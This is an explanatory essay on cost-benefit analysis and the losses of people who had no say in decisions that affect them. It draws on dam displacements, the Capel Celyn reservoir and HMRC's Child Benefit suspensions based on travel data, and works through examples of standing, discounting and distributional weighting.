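# Costs imposed on people without a voice: cost-benefit reasoning, shared fate and AI-driven decisions

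## What does it mean to bear a cost without having a voice?

Public decisions often help many people but impose heavy costs on a few. A reservoir supplies a city but floods somebody's farm. A fraud check saves tax money but cuts off some innocent people's income. Economists use cost-benefit analysis to express such gains and losses in money and subtract the losses from the gains. Philosophers and lawyers also ask whether the losers agreed, or at least had a say. Here, a person has a voice if they had a real chance to influence the decision beforehand, whether by consent, vote, veto, bargaining or a hearing. The central question is whether a cost counts for more, or counts differently, when the person who bears it had no such chance.

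Bava Mahariya's family lived in Jalsindhi, a village on the bank of the Narmada river in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. The Sardar Sarovar dam flooded the village and the family's house and fields. According to Oral History Narmada's *Bava Mahariya*, the family kept moving higher up the hills as the water rose and refused to resettle far from the river. Mahariya was a leader of the Narmada Bachao Andolan, the movement against the dam. In *Development-Forced Displacement and Resettlement*, the anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith describes such moves as fundamentally political, because one party uses its power to relocate another. They are also permanent, since people cannot return to flooded land the way war refugees can sometimes return home.

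Sharna Vincent, who lives in the north-east of England, had booked a family trip to Portugal for October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. Two years later, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, wrote to her that it was stopping her payments because it had information that she had left the country. She rang the helpline and explained that she had worked for the same company for thirty years, but the staff "weren't interested", she told The Detail for its report *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit*.

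Her name had come up when the Home Office compared benefit records with airline passenger data, which show who intended to fly, not who flew. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted 23,794 suspended claims in the scheme's first rollout (*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, 2026). By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of them as eligible, or about 14,000 claimants, and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. The true share of eligible claimants may be somewhat lower, because HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

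### Four ways of lacking a voice

Some of those who bear costs, including infants, animals and people not yet born, cannot speak at all. A reservoir can affect all of them. A University of Queensland textbook chapter, *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, explains why analysts find it hard to account for them. Infants have no developed preferences to measure and no money to express them with. Effects on future generations look small once analysts discount them, counting later gains and losses for less than present ones. The chapter recommends including everyone a project affects, whether or not they can convey what they want. Even when they are counted, somebody else has to speak for them. Parents usually do this for infants, but people not yet born have nobody with a comparable tie to them.

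Other people can speak but are excluded by a rule. The rule may concern borders, as in the Queensland textbook's example of a state government that leaves the neighbouring state's residents out of its analysis. It may also concern formal title to land. Gasper (2014), in *The Ethics of Economic Development and Human Displacement*, observes that the people in the way of a project often come from weaker and ethnically distinct groups, whom officials push aside because they lack such title. Oliver-Smith reports that the World Bank weakened the protection its guidelines gave to people without title. Exclusion differs from an infant's inability to speak because the people who make the rules can end it.

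It is harder to say whether people who are heard and then ignored have a voice. In the 1950s Liverpool wanted to flood the Welsh-speaking village of Capel Celyn to supply the city with water. In Hansard's *Capel Celyn Reservoir (50th Anniversary) Debate* (2015), the local MP, Liz Saville Roberts, recalled that the city obtained a private Act of Parliament in 1957 and so avoided any need for consent from the Welsh planning authorities. She said 35 of the 36 Welsh MPs voted against it, though other accounts give 27 against at the second reading and none in favour. The villagers protested as people with a voice are expected to, forming a committee and marching on Liverpool Town Hall. The youngest marcher remembered, in an account reprinted by History Revealed, that people spat at them and threw rotten tomatoes.

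Someone who loses a fair vote has still had a voice, so the test has to be whether anything the objectors did could have changed the outcome. At Capel Celyn the chance was slim, because only thirty-six Welsh members sat in a House of more than six hundred, and the route through Parliament bypassed the bodies closest to the village that could have refused. It is probably fairest to say that the villagers had a hearing but very little voice. Gasper gives a starker example from southern Peru, where in the 1980s the state took 2,400 hectares from a peasant community for a copper mine. The community filed an official objection, but it had no effect.

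Before the letter arrived, Sharna Vincent's position was different again. She could speak and vote, and the law entitled her to the benefit, but nobody, including her, knew that she would lose out. HMRC staff accepted before the rollout that the scheme would catch some eligible people. They estimated that these would be less than 1% of all recipients and described the cost to them as a "small additional administrational burden". People like Vincent are statistical victims, meaning that planners can foresee that someone will bear the cost but not who. Such victims cannot organise as the residents of Capel Celyn did, because they do not know they are a group until the letters go out.

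One person can lack a voice in several of these ways in turn. Vincent was a statistic until HMRC suspended her payments, and then she was a caller on a helpline who was heard but ignored. HMRC has since partly closed this gap. In the second rollout, from March 2026, it gave claimants a voice by allowing them a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended any payments.

### Standing, weight, consent, compensation and shared fate

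Discussions of these cases tend to run several ideas together. A dam shows that they come apart.

Standing means having one's gains and losses counted at all in a cost-benefit analysis. Whittington and MacRae introduced the term in 1986. A planner who enters the price of Mahariya's fields in the cost column gives him standing, even without ever speaking to him. People can also have a voice without standing. In the 1970s the American government wanted to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, on land that included the ancestral home of the Yavapai people, and offered enormous sums for the site. The Yavapai answered that the land was their mother and that nobody sells their mother. Their legal and political position was strong enough to block the project regardless of what the analysts counted, so their voice amounted to a veto. Engineers later used cost-benefit analysis to find an alternative, a series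 of smaller dams that displaced none of the Yavapai. But, as Gasper notes, the analysis itself did not address what the Yavapai cared about.

Moral weight is how much a cost counts for or against a decision, compared with an equal cost to someone else. It is a matter of degree, unlike standing, which a person either has or lacks. A loss keeps its moral weight even when an analyst leaves it out, which is why leaving it out is a mistake. Including the loss does not guarantee that it gets the right weight. Analysts by convention give equal weights to everyone with standing, but they measure losses in money, which may make a poor household's loss look small.

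Consent is permission that a person was free to refuse, given in advance and with knowledge of what it involves. It is the strongest form of voice, since withholding it stops the project. A family that can bargain over where it will move, but has no right to stay, has a weaker form of voice and has not consented. Some Indian villagers were in a similar position. According to Narmada Samachar (2005), the newsletter of the movement against the dam and so not a neutral source, India's Supreme Court ruled in March 2005 for families from Jalsindhi and the village of Picchodi who had gone to court over their rehabilitation. Two decades into the struggle, these families got a real hearing on the terms of their displacement, but no chance to refuse the dam.

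Compensation makes up for a loss with money, land or something else. The authorities found homes for the people of Capel Celyn, which was compensation of a sort, but the villagers had not consented. *The village drowned to give another nation water*, in The Independent, reported that the resentment remained 45 years later. People can also consent without being compensated, as when a farmer gives up a field for the town's water supply and wants nothing in return. The usual standard in cost-benefit analysis is the compensation test (also known as the Kaldor-Hicks rule), under which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Gasper objects that the test leaves actual payment to the discretion of those in power. Real payments can be small. By April 2026 HMRC had restored and backdated many suspended benefits, but had paid compensation to only 51 claimants,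 £3,200 in all, or about £63 each.

Shared fate means that those who decide are exposed to the same harms as those affected. Liverpool's councillors did not live in the valley they flooded. If they had let the villagers decide by ballot, the villagers would have had a voice, but the councillors would still have had nothing to lose. A village headman who signed away the whole valley, including his own house, without asking his neighbours would share their fate but give them no voice.

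### Three answers to the central question

Suppose a project brings a total benefit B, and n people who had no voice each suffer a loss L, measured in the same units.

On the equal-weight answer, the project is worth B − nL, the same as if those n people had all taken part in the decision. A family whose field is flooded loses just as much whether it argued against the dam or never heard of it. If having no say made a loss count for more, a villager who was outvoted would matter less than a neighbour whom nobody asked, and it is hard to see why that should be so.

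In the undercounting answer, the formula stays the same but the numbers are in doubt. Planners have only an estimate of L, and people without a voice are not there to correct it. In the Child Benefit scheme, for example, HMRC was about right on how many people would be affected (14,000 claimants, or about 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit), but it misjudged what each would go through. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. Jessica Paine, a self-employed lecturer who had postponed a work trip to Mexico, told The Detail that she sent in all her bank statements and all her medical records. The scheme's headline return of 14 to 1 left out such costs to claimants, because HMRC calculated it as fraud and error prevented for every £1 spent on preventing it. Gasper also finds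 "dramatic undercounting" of human and environmental costs in development projects, along with exaggerated benefits, so a proper correction may have to change both the cost and the benefit figures.

HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, or roughly £4,300 for each of the 14,000 wrongly suspended claimants. If one takes the savings at face value and ignores the cost of running the scheme, the average loss to those claimants would have to exceed that figure to outweigh the gains. Child Benefit for a first child is about £27 a week, so the harm would have to lie mostly in distress, debt and time. The scheme as a whole might well still show a net gain if these losses were counted, but its design is harder to justify. In the pilot, staff first checked payroll tax records and removed people with continuing jobs in Britain. That check would very likely have cleared Vincent,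 though not Paine, since payroll records do not cover the self-employed. HMRC dropped the check before the rollout, and the National Audit Office concluded that HMRC suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to.

On the further-wrong answer, imposing a cost on people who had no say wrongs them, and L does not include that wrong. The wrong would remain even if the loss were measured exactly and the winners paid it in full. Supporters disagree about how strong this claim is. Gasper describes the work of Penz, Drydyk and Bose, who hold that people facing displacement have rights to good reasons, protection from victimization, a share of the benefits, and empowerment, which includes fair negotiation. These rights have finite weight. In the notation above, each person's treatment adds a wrong W, so the project is worth B − nL − nW, which is still positive if the benefit is large enough.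 Oxfam Australia holds instead that governments may not override the free, prior and informed consent of local communities in the name of the national interest, so no B is large enough to justify doing so. Gasper worries that a general veto would also go to rich groups.

It can be hard to tell from a real case which answer fits. The resentment over Capel Celyn may have lasted because new houses did not replace a village with its own chapel, school and language, which would mean that somebody undercounted the loss. Or it may have lasted because of what The Independent called "high-handed colonial treatment", and then better houses would not have cured it. Only full compensation, which is rare, would separate the two explanations.

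### The decision in the single case and the decision to use the system

An AI-driven decision is one that an AI system makes, or that people make while largely following its output. Other people usually decide earlier whether to build or use such a system. The Child Benefit scheme did not involve AI, as far as the National Audit Office describes it. It matched one set of records against another, and HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend payments. But the decision to set up the scheme was still separate from the decisions to suspend payments, and the two kinds of decision raise different problems.

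Stopping Sharna Vincent's payments was a decision about one identifiable person. She could have replied beforehand if HMRC had sent her a letter, and she could appeal afterwards. But a decision made months earlier had made her suspension likely. In May 2025 a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff removed the payroll check, largely because HMRC had to use temporary workers who lacked the experience to carry it out. At that point the victims were only statistical. No individual could appeal against the decision, so claimants could have a voice only through someone who spoke for them in general. HMRC employed customer service specialists who might have done this, but the team running the scheme did not consult them. In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee to welcome the watchdog's findings. Such accountability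 after the event is worth having, but it gave claimants no voice in the 2025 decision.

Nobody seems to have decided to make one of the most harmful changes. The pilot covered absences over the previous twelve months, while the rollout covered the previous five years. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A right to be heard before decisions would not have helped much here, because there was no point at which anyone could have been heard.

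The decision to build an AI system affects more people than the decision to use one in a benefits office. Building it can impose costs on people the system never makes a decision about, who will receive no decision letter and have nothing to appeal against.

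## Whose losses does cost-benefit analysis count?

Cost-benefit analysis can count the losses of people who will never be notified of a decision, because an analyst can include those losses without asking them. This should make the method attractive to anyone who worries about people without a voice. But at every step someone has to choose which losses to include and how large to estimate them, and the person choosing is rarely the one who bears them.

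British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which is mandatory for government departments that plan significant spending. They first describe what would happen if the government carried on as before, and list how each option would differ from that. The list is meant to be wide. HM Treasury treats as a social cost any effect that at least one affected party sees as a disadvantage, so a flooded graveyard belongs on it along with a flooded field. Next the officials decide who has standing. Then they price the effects, starting from market prices. Where no market exists, they infer a value from what people do (how much more they pay for a house near a park, for instance) or, less reliably, ask people what they would be willing to pay. They discount later gains and losses to their value today. Finally they add up the benefits and subtract the costs. With B_t and C_t for the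 benefits and costs of year t, and D_t for that year's discount factor:

net present social value = the sum, over all years, of D_t × (B_t − C_t)

HM Treasury does not let officials decide on this number alone. They must also consider the risks, the effects they cannot price, and who gains and who loses, and a project can still go ahead if its priced costs exceed its priced benefits. But officials first rank the options by their priced effects, so they have to make a separate case for any loss without a price.

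### How economists came to add up gains and losses

Subtracting one person's loss from another's gain needs a justification, since the villager whose field is flooded does not get the city's water. The easiest change for economists to justify is a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and no one worse off. Ravi Kanbur, a development economist, explains why they did not limit themselves to such changes in his half of Cernea and Kanbur (2002), *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement*. The Pareto rule fully protects people without a voice, because a single uncompensated loss blocks a project even if the loser never speaks. But it also blocks nearly every project, along with any tax on the rich to help the poor.

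Utilitarians proposed instead to add up everyone's happiness. Lionel Robbins had once found this appealing, but in 1932 he attacked it as unscientific. He later wrote that his doubts were brought to a head by a story about an Indian official who explained utilitarian ethics to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied, "I am ten times as capable of happiness as that untouchable over there." Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not think of an observation that would prove him wrong. He concluded that economists could trace a policy's consequences but had no scientific basis for saying that its gains outweighed its losses.

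Roy Harrod answered in 1938 with the example of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal benefited the community in general but reduced the value of the landlords' land. If nobody may compare that loss with the general gain, an economist cannot recommend even repeal. Harrod thought such an adviser "had better be suppressed completely".

Nicholas Kaldor proposed a solution the following year, using the same example. The government could tax the people whose incomes had risen and pay the landlords everything they had lost. If money would be left over, repeal could make everybody better off, and an economist could recommend it without comparing one person's happiness with another's. Kaldor added that the economist did not need to show that nobody would in fact suffer. John Hicks endorsed the idea later in 1939, and it became known as the compensation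 test.

Kanbur suggests that "compensation in principle" would be a more honest label, since nobody has to pay anything. He also argues that without payment the test loses the feature that recommended it. Let g be each person's gain in money, with a negative number for each loser. The winners could compensate the losers exactly when the g's add up to more than zero. If they do pay, nobody ends up below zero, and the result is a Pareto improvement. If they don't, the losers stay worse off, and the only remaining argument for the project is the positive total. That total gives every person's pound a weight of one, so the economist has compared people after all, by counting a pound lost by a farm labourer the same as a pound gained by a banker. Distributional weights, covered in the next section, would change this. Robbins's Brahmin had to claim his factor of ten, but under the unpaid test a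 man with ten times his neighbour's money gets something like it automatically, because he can offer so much more for whatever he wants.

The same thing happens in official cost-benefit analysis. HM Treasury treats money that passes from one party to another, with no good or service in return, as an economic transfer. It is a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient, so it cancels out. Pure compensation for a displaced family would be such a transfer, so the net figure is the same whether or not the family gets the money. Officials have to show transfers in a separate analysis of who gains and who loses, but that analysis does not change the total. Wrongly stopped Child Benefit also cancels out, because the claimant's loss equals the government's saving. Only the claimant's distress and hours on the telephone would remain as net costs.

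In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that a change can pass the compensation test and so can its reversal. Suppose that without a dam, a household in a valley has two sacks of grain and a household in a city has one tank of water. The dam would flood half the valley household's field, leaving it with one sack, and would give the city household a second tank. Each household would rather have one sack and one tank than two sacks or two tanks.

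The dam passes the test because the city household could hand over one tank. The valley household would then have a sack and a tank, which is better than two sacks, and the city household would still have the one tank it had before. But once the dam is standing, demolishing it passes too. The valley household would be back to two sacks and could hand one to the city household, which would then have a sack and a tank, which is better than two tanks. The valley household would be no worse off than with the dam. Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Actual payment also prevents this cycle, because every step would then leave someone better off and no one worse off.

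### A reservoir at three prices

The verdict depends on a sum of money, so the price put on each loss matters a great deal. Suppose a reservoir supplies 100,000 city households and is worth £300 to each after construction costs, or £30 million in total. It also displaces 2,000 households from a valley. Three analysts agree on all of this and differ only in how they price the loss of a home there.

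| How the analyst prices the loss | Loss per displaced household | Total loss | Net gain | What each city household would have to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £2,000 | £4 million | £26 million | £40 |
| Market price of titled land | £4,000 | £8 million | £22 million | £80 |
| Willingness to accept | £10,000 | £20 million | £10 million | £200 |
| Break-even | £15,000 | £30 million | £0 | £300 |

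The first analyst uses willingness to pay, which here means the most a household would pay to keep its home. A poor family cannot offer more than it can raise, however much the home means to it, so the figure partly measures the family's income.

The second analyst goes to the land register. HM Treasury uses a similar approach to illustrate the pricing of inputs, in which the analyst of an energy project starts from the market price of the land it needs. Fields without a deed, shared grazing and fish from the river have no such price. Even for titled land, the market price is probably too low. A family that could have sold at that price but did not presumably values its home more highly, at least after allowing for the trouble of moving.

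The third analyst uses willingness to accept, the least a household would take in return for leaving. Income does not cap this figure, and it can be far higher than willingness to pay when money cannot buy a substitute. A family can replace a lost cart, but it cannot buy another valley with the same neighbours and graves. For the Yavapai, who refused to sell their land for the Orme Dam at any price, the figure had no upper limit. One such household would make the total loss infinite and cause the reservoir to fail the cost-benefit test, so pricing losses this way comes close to giving each household a veto.

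The compensation test itself seems to require the third figure. Kaldor's landlords were to end up no worse off than before, and the sum that achieves this for a displaced family is by definition the least it would accept. Willingness to pay instead measures whether the families could afford to buy off the project. They could not, with £4 million between them against the city's £30 million. But if they would accept no less than £16,000 each, the city could not afford to buy them out either, since that would take £32 million. Neither side can afford to buy out the other, so the result depends on who is assumed to own the valley at the start. An analyst who uses willingness to pay to value the families' losses is in effect assuming that the city owns it.

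The higher figure can reasonably be distrusted, because nobody has to back a stated willingness to accept with money, and a family that expects a payment has an incentive to exaggerate. HM Treasury warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent, and prefers evidence from what people do. It describes these surveys in terms of what people would be willing to pay, which avoids this kind of exaggeration but means that income again limits their answers.

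In wellbeing valuation, an alternative method, researchers ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10 instead of asking them about money. They then estimate statistically how circumstances such as unemployment or nearby green space affect the ratings. A one-point change for one person for one year is one "wellbeing year", to which the Treasury assigns a standard price. If displacement lowered a woman's satisfaction by two points for five years, her loss would be ten wellbeing years whether she was rich or poor. But to estimate that loss, somebody must already have followed displaced families for long enough to find out how they fared.

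When every estimate is doubtful, the break-even line may be the most useful one in the table. HM Treasury calls this figure a switching value and requires officials to calculate it for the option they prefer. Officials then don't need to know exactly what a home in the valley is worth, only whether its loss could plausibly exceed £15,000. The 2,000 households could help to answer that if they were asked.

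### Who has standing

The price put on a household's loss matters only if the analysis counts that loss. More than three decades after Whittington and MacRae named this issue "standing", Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) observed in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis* that most government agencies give their analysts only permissive or vague guidance on it. Their paper divides the issue into where the jurisdiction's boundary lies, which people inside it count, and which of those people's preferences count.

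The British rule on the first of these is unusually definite. HM Treasury defines social value as value to UK residents, excluding "potential residents or visitors". As exceptions, analysts may include people such as service personnel posted abroad, and for a foreign aid project they should count the costs and benefits in the country that receives the aid. But if a British project that was not foreign aid harmed a fishing village in another country, analysts would ordinarily not count the villagers' losses.

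A boundary of this kind can reverse a result. Suppose again that each of the 2,000 displaced households loses £16,000. The total loss is £32 million, and the reservoir fails the cost-benefit test by £2 million. If a national border crosses the valley and 300 of the households live on the far side, the counted loss drops to £27.2 million. The reservoir then passes by £2.8 million, although it floods the same homes.

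Within the United Kingdom, the current guidance is more inclusive. Officials responsible for a local project should consider its effects on other parts of the country and, if they judge these significant, describe and estimate them and include them in the analysis. Had Liverpool followed that rule in the 1950s, the people of Capel Celyn would have had standing in the city's calculation. But Liverpool's officials would have decided whether the loss of one Welsh village was significant.

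As an example of the second question, Boardman and colleagues ask whether undocumented residents should have standing. Excluding them affects the sum in the same way as excluding people outside the border. The residents still bear the cost, but the project looks better because the analyst has left them out.

It is less obvious which preferences to count. Textbook authors generally refuse standing to criminal preferences. In the University of Queensland chapter's example, a car thief's willingness to pay for the chance to steal cars does not count as a benefit. Boardman and colleagues add public goods that express "moral sentiments". A city resident who will never visit the valley may still mind that the reservoir will flood it. If each of the 100,000 city households would pay £20 to prevent that, counting the sentiment adds £2 million to the costs. But an analyst who counts sympathy needs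 a reason to leave out hostility, since some city residents might also pay to see an unpopular minority moved on. This makes the preferences of people who are not affected themselves a risky protection for people without a voice.

### Losses that fall later

The period an analysis covers also limits whose losses count. Under the Green Book, this is normally 60 years for new infrastructure, 30 for refurbished buildings, and ten for regulations and most other proposals. A loss that a new reservoir causes in year 61 is not counted unless officials have agreed a longer period with the Treasury, as they are supposed to do for nuclear waste and some other long-lived problems.

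For losses inside the period, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the discount rate at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% from year 31 to year 75. At these rates, a pound in year 50 is worth about 20 pence today, and one in year 60 about 15 pence. Suppose the reservoir becomes unsafe after 60 years, and the government has to move another 2,000 households from below the dam at a loss of £10,000 each. Most of the people in those households have not been born yet. Discounting reduces their loss from £20 million to £2.9 million. If the losses of today's families are valued by willingness to accept, including this future loss lowers the net gain from £10 million to about £7 million. Without discounting, there would be a net loss of £10 million.

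Three ideas are combined in the 3.5%, and they are not equally good reasons for shrinking the losses of those households:

rate = pure time preference (0.5%) + catastrophic risk (1%) + wealth effect (1.0 × 2%)

The wealth effect is the largest. HM Treasury assumes that consumption per person grows by 2% a year, and that an extra pound is worth proportionately less to people who have more. This is reasonable if the losers will be richer, but the 2% is a national average, and the families below the dam may not have shared in the growth. A year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise, so HM Treasury leaves the wealth effect out for health and uses a discount rate of 1.5%. If losing a home is more like losing health than losing income, the same rate would put the losses of the 2,000 future households at £8.7 million, and the net gain would fall to about £1.3 million.

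Catastrophic risk allows for disasters unrelated to the project, and includes a small premium because a project's benefits tend to rise and fall with the economy. Pure time preference is society's impatience, and it has attracted the most ethical criticism because people who have not been born are not impatient for anything. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern concluded that impatience does not ethically justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. The Treasury therefore asks for a second calculation without pure time preference whenever an analysis runs beyond 50 years. For the reservoir, this raises the future households' loss from £2.9 million to £3.8 million, a much smaller difference than that between using the ordinary rate and the health rate.

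In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend lowering the discount rate to 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They think 2% growth is too optimistic and would use 1.5%, but they also assume that extra income loses value somewhat faster as people get richer, so the wealth effect hardly changes. Most of the cut comes from a new allowance for rare economic disasters that would leave people much poorer than today. In September 2026, Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would lower the rate to 3%, with full details to follow at the budget on 28 October.

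If the government adopts the whole schedule, a pound lost in year 60 will count for about 20 pence instead of 15. That helps people who lose late. It doesn't help the people a reservoir displaces at the start, because their losses come before any discounting, and it may well hurt them. Under the new schedule, the present value of a water supply worth the same amount every year for 60 years rises by about 11%, while the value placed on a home lost in the first year doesn't change. If the £30 million was calculated at the old rates, and the city pays for construction at the outset, the break-even loss per household would rise from £15,000 to more than £16,600. Ministers have presented the change as fairer to long-term projects, and it probably is fairer to the people who benefit from them.

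Freeman and Groom also want to drop the second calculation, which leaves out impatience. Instead, analysts of projects that affect later generations would publish the undiscounted gains and losses year by year, so that fairness could be discussed separately. A minister would then see £20 million of losses in year 60 rather than £2.9 million included in a total. This is more transparent, but it leaves the minister to decide how much weight to give the larger figure. They add that valuing the option to wait and learn deals with irreversible effects better than ordinary discounting does. This seems right for a valley, because a government that holds off now can still flood it next year but cannot restore it after flooding it.

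### Do gains and losses even out over many projects?

One old defence of the unpaid compensation test is that although every project has losers, they are different people each time. A family that loses a field to a reservoir, the argument goes, gains from the next railway and the next bridge. Kanbur cites two economists who made this argument cautiously. Harold Hotelling wrote in 1938 that with many improvements, the law of averages would equalise the benefits to some extent, "but never completely". He wanted compensation, or at least relief to cover subsistence, wherever a loss meant serious hardship. A. Henderson argued in 1947 that everyone would probably be better off in the end if there were many changes and the gains and losses fell at random. Kanbur adds that the projects must not be large, and finds that big dams meet neither requirement.

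The invented reservoir shows how much the defence depends on these conditions. Suppose a lottery picks the losers, which is the best case for the defence. Each reservoir forces 2,000 of the 102,000 households to move, at a loss of £10,000 each, and the rest gain £300 each. After 50 such reservoirs, the average household has moved once and is nearly £5,000 ahead. But about a quarter of households have moved at least twice, and they are worse off than if no reservoirs had been built, since two moves cost £20,000 and the other 48 reservoirs bring in only £14,400. Even after 500 reservoirs, when the average household has moved ten times, about 7% would still be behind. Gains and losses even out quickly for a rerouted bus or a new parking rule, where a loss is about the size of a gain, but far too slowly when a single loss cancels more than thirty gains.

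Real losers are not chosen by lottery either, since a city household can gain from one reservoir after another without ever living on a dam site. The pricing method can also decide which valley loses. Suppose two valleys would suit a reservoir equally well, and each has 2,000 households that would be equally sorry to leave. Each household could pay £2,000 to stay in one valley and £6,000 in the other. The reservoir's calculated net gain is £26 million in the poorer valley and £18 million in the richer one, so an analyst who relies on willingness to pay will always recommend the poorer valley. If the move leaves its people poorer still, the analysis for the next project will put an even lower value on their losses.

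Kanbur concludes that economists' own logic commits them to support identifying who loses from each project and designing compensation for them. He would add general safety nets for the people such schemes miss. He thinks some poor people will still end up worse off, despite every effort to redesign a project and compensate its losers. Calling off the reservoir would spare them, but it would also leave some city households, which may be just as poor, without water.

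## Should losses to poorer people count for more?

An analyst who subtracts the valley's £20 million loss from the city's £30 million gain treats a pound as worth the same to everyone, which is hard to believe. A family on £15,000 a year that loses £500 may go without heating, while a family on £150,000 may barely notice the loss. The more money people have, the less an extra pound adds to their welfare, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income. Analysts can correct for this with a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a pound count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

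### How the weights work

Suppose that whenever a person's income rises by 1%, the value of one more pound to that person falls by about ε%. At income y, an extra pound is then worth y^(−ε), in units that are the same for everyone. To get a group's weight, an analyst divides the value of a pound at the group's median income by its value at the national median:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^ε

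HM Treasury sets ε at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. Officials first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households, since a single person lives better on £30,000 than a family of four does. Then they multiply each group's gain or loss by its weight.

In the reservoir example, 100,000 city households gain £300 each and 2,000 displaced valley households lose £10,000 each. Suppose the city households earn the national median, so that their weight is 1. If the valley households earn half the median, their weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Their £20 million loss counts as £49.2 million, and the net gain of £10 million becomes a net loss of about £19 million.

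| Displaced households' income, as a share of the national median | Weight | Weighted loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 0.59 | £11.8 million | £18.2 million gain |
| 100% | 1 | £20 million | £10 million gain |
| 73% | 1.5 | £30 million | £0 |
| 50% | 2.46 | £49.2 million | £19.2 million loss |
| 25% | 6.06 | £121.3 million | £91.3 million loss |

The result changes sign at a weight of 1.5, which corresponds to an income of about 73% of the median.

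Officials also need a value for ε, and economists disagree about it. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), the economist Daniel Acland reports a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from recent research. HM Treasury itself uses 1.0 for what is in theory the same quantity when it discounts future gains and losses. For a valley on half the median income, choosing among these values doesn't change the result, because the reservoir fails at any ε above about 0.58. For a valley on 80% of the median, the reservoir passes by £3.3 million if ε is 1.3 but fails by about £1.3 million if ε is 2.0.

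Acland describes weighting as the removal of a bias. The same harm shows up as fewer dollars when it falls on a poorer person, so an analyst who adds up dollars undercounts it. In the example of the two valleys, the households were equally sorry to leave, but those in the poorer valley could pay £2,000 to stay and those in the richer one £6,000, so the analyst always chose to flood the poorer valley. Suppose incomes are half the median in the poorer valley and one and a half times the median in the richer one. With ε at 1.3, weighting changes the £2,000 to about £4,900 and the £6,000 to about £3,500, so the analyst now floods the richer valley. But if the households are equally sorry, the weighted figures should be equal, and with these incomes that happens only when ε is 1, so 1.3 overcorrects. Weighting removes the bias exactly only if ε matches the rate at which willingness to pay rises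 with income.

### Why the formula fits the loss of a home badly

HM Treasury's rule multiplies the whole change in a group's income by a single weight, calculated at the income the group starts with. This is fine for the city households, since £300 hardly changes what a pound is worth to them. It is much less suitable for a loss of £10,000 to a family that lives on £15,000. As the family gets poorer, each further pound it loses hurts more than the last, so the weight ought to rise along the way. If m is the national median, y the family's income and L its loss, the exact figure is

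weighted loss = ∫ (m/x)^1.3 dx, from x = y − L to x = y

Suppose the national median is £30,000 and the family takes the whole loss in one year, which leaves it with £5,000. The first pound lost has a weight of 2.46 and the last has a weight of more than 10. The whole loss counts as about £48,000, nearly twice the £24,600 that officials would get from the simple rule. If the losses of all 2,000 families were weighted this way, the reservoir's net loss would be about £66 million instead of £19 million.

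The family would avoid most of this extra harm if it could spread the loss over time. At £500 a year for twenty years, the loss would count as about £25,200, close to the official figure. But the family would need savings or a willing lender to do this, and it has little to borrow against now that it has lost its land.

The simple rule instead overstates the harm if £10,000 is the least that the family would accept for leaving, as it was for the third analyst in the reservoir example. The harm then equals the benefit of receiving £10,000 on top of an income of £15,000. Each pound of that payment is worth a little less to the family than the one before, so if they received it all in one year, it would count as about £17,500 (assuming that the move doesn't itself change what money is worth to them). The reservoir still fails the cost-benefit test, but by only £5 million. Officials can apply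 the simple rule without saying what the £10,000 measures.

Weights can't correct a bad valuation either. If the analyst values a home at the £2,000 that a poor family could pay to keep it, a weight of 2.46 raises the loss to about £4,900. That is less than half of what the family would accept to give it up, and the reservoir passes the cost-benefit test by about £20 million. A household that grazes animals on land it has no title to may have no recorded loss for the weight to increase.

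### How governments have used weights

Officials have had weights available for decades but have seldom used them. The World Bank added them to its guidance for appraising projects in 1980. About a decade later, Ian Little and James Mirrlees, two economists who had helped to develop such methods, reported that the Bank's staff had hardly applied them. In Britain today, HM Treasury lets officials use weights but requires them to show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. Officials need only describe small distributional effects, but they must estimate the effects on people's welfare where redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are highly significant. A reservoir that takes the homes of 2,000 poor households would presumably require such an estimate.

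American agencies follow Circular A-4 when they analyse proposed regulations. The president's Office of Management and Budget issued it in 2003 and revised it in November 2023. The revision allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with an ε of 1.4. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, note that agencies still had to present the traditional estimate. In the final text, the budget office added that agencies should not treat the weighted estimate as the main one if it was less informative. The new rules applied to proposed regulations from 1 March 2024. That year Acland, then at the Food and Drug Administration, worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

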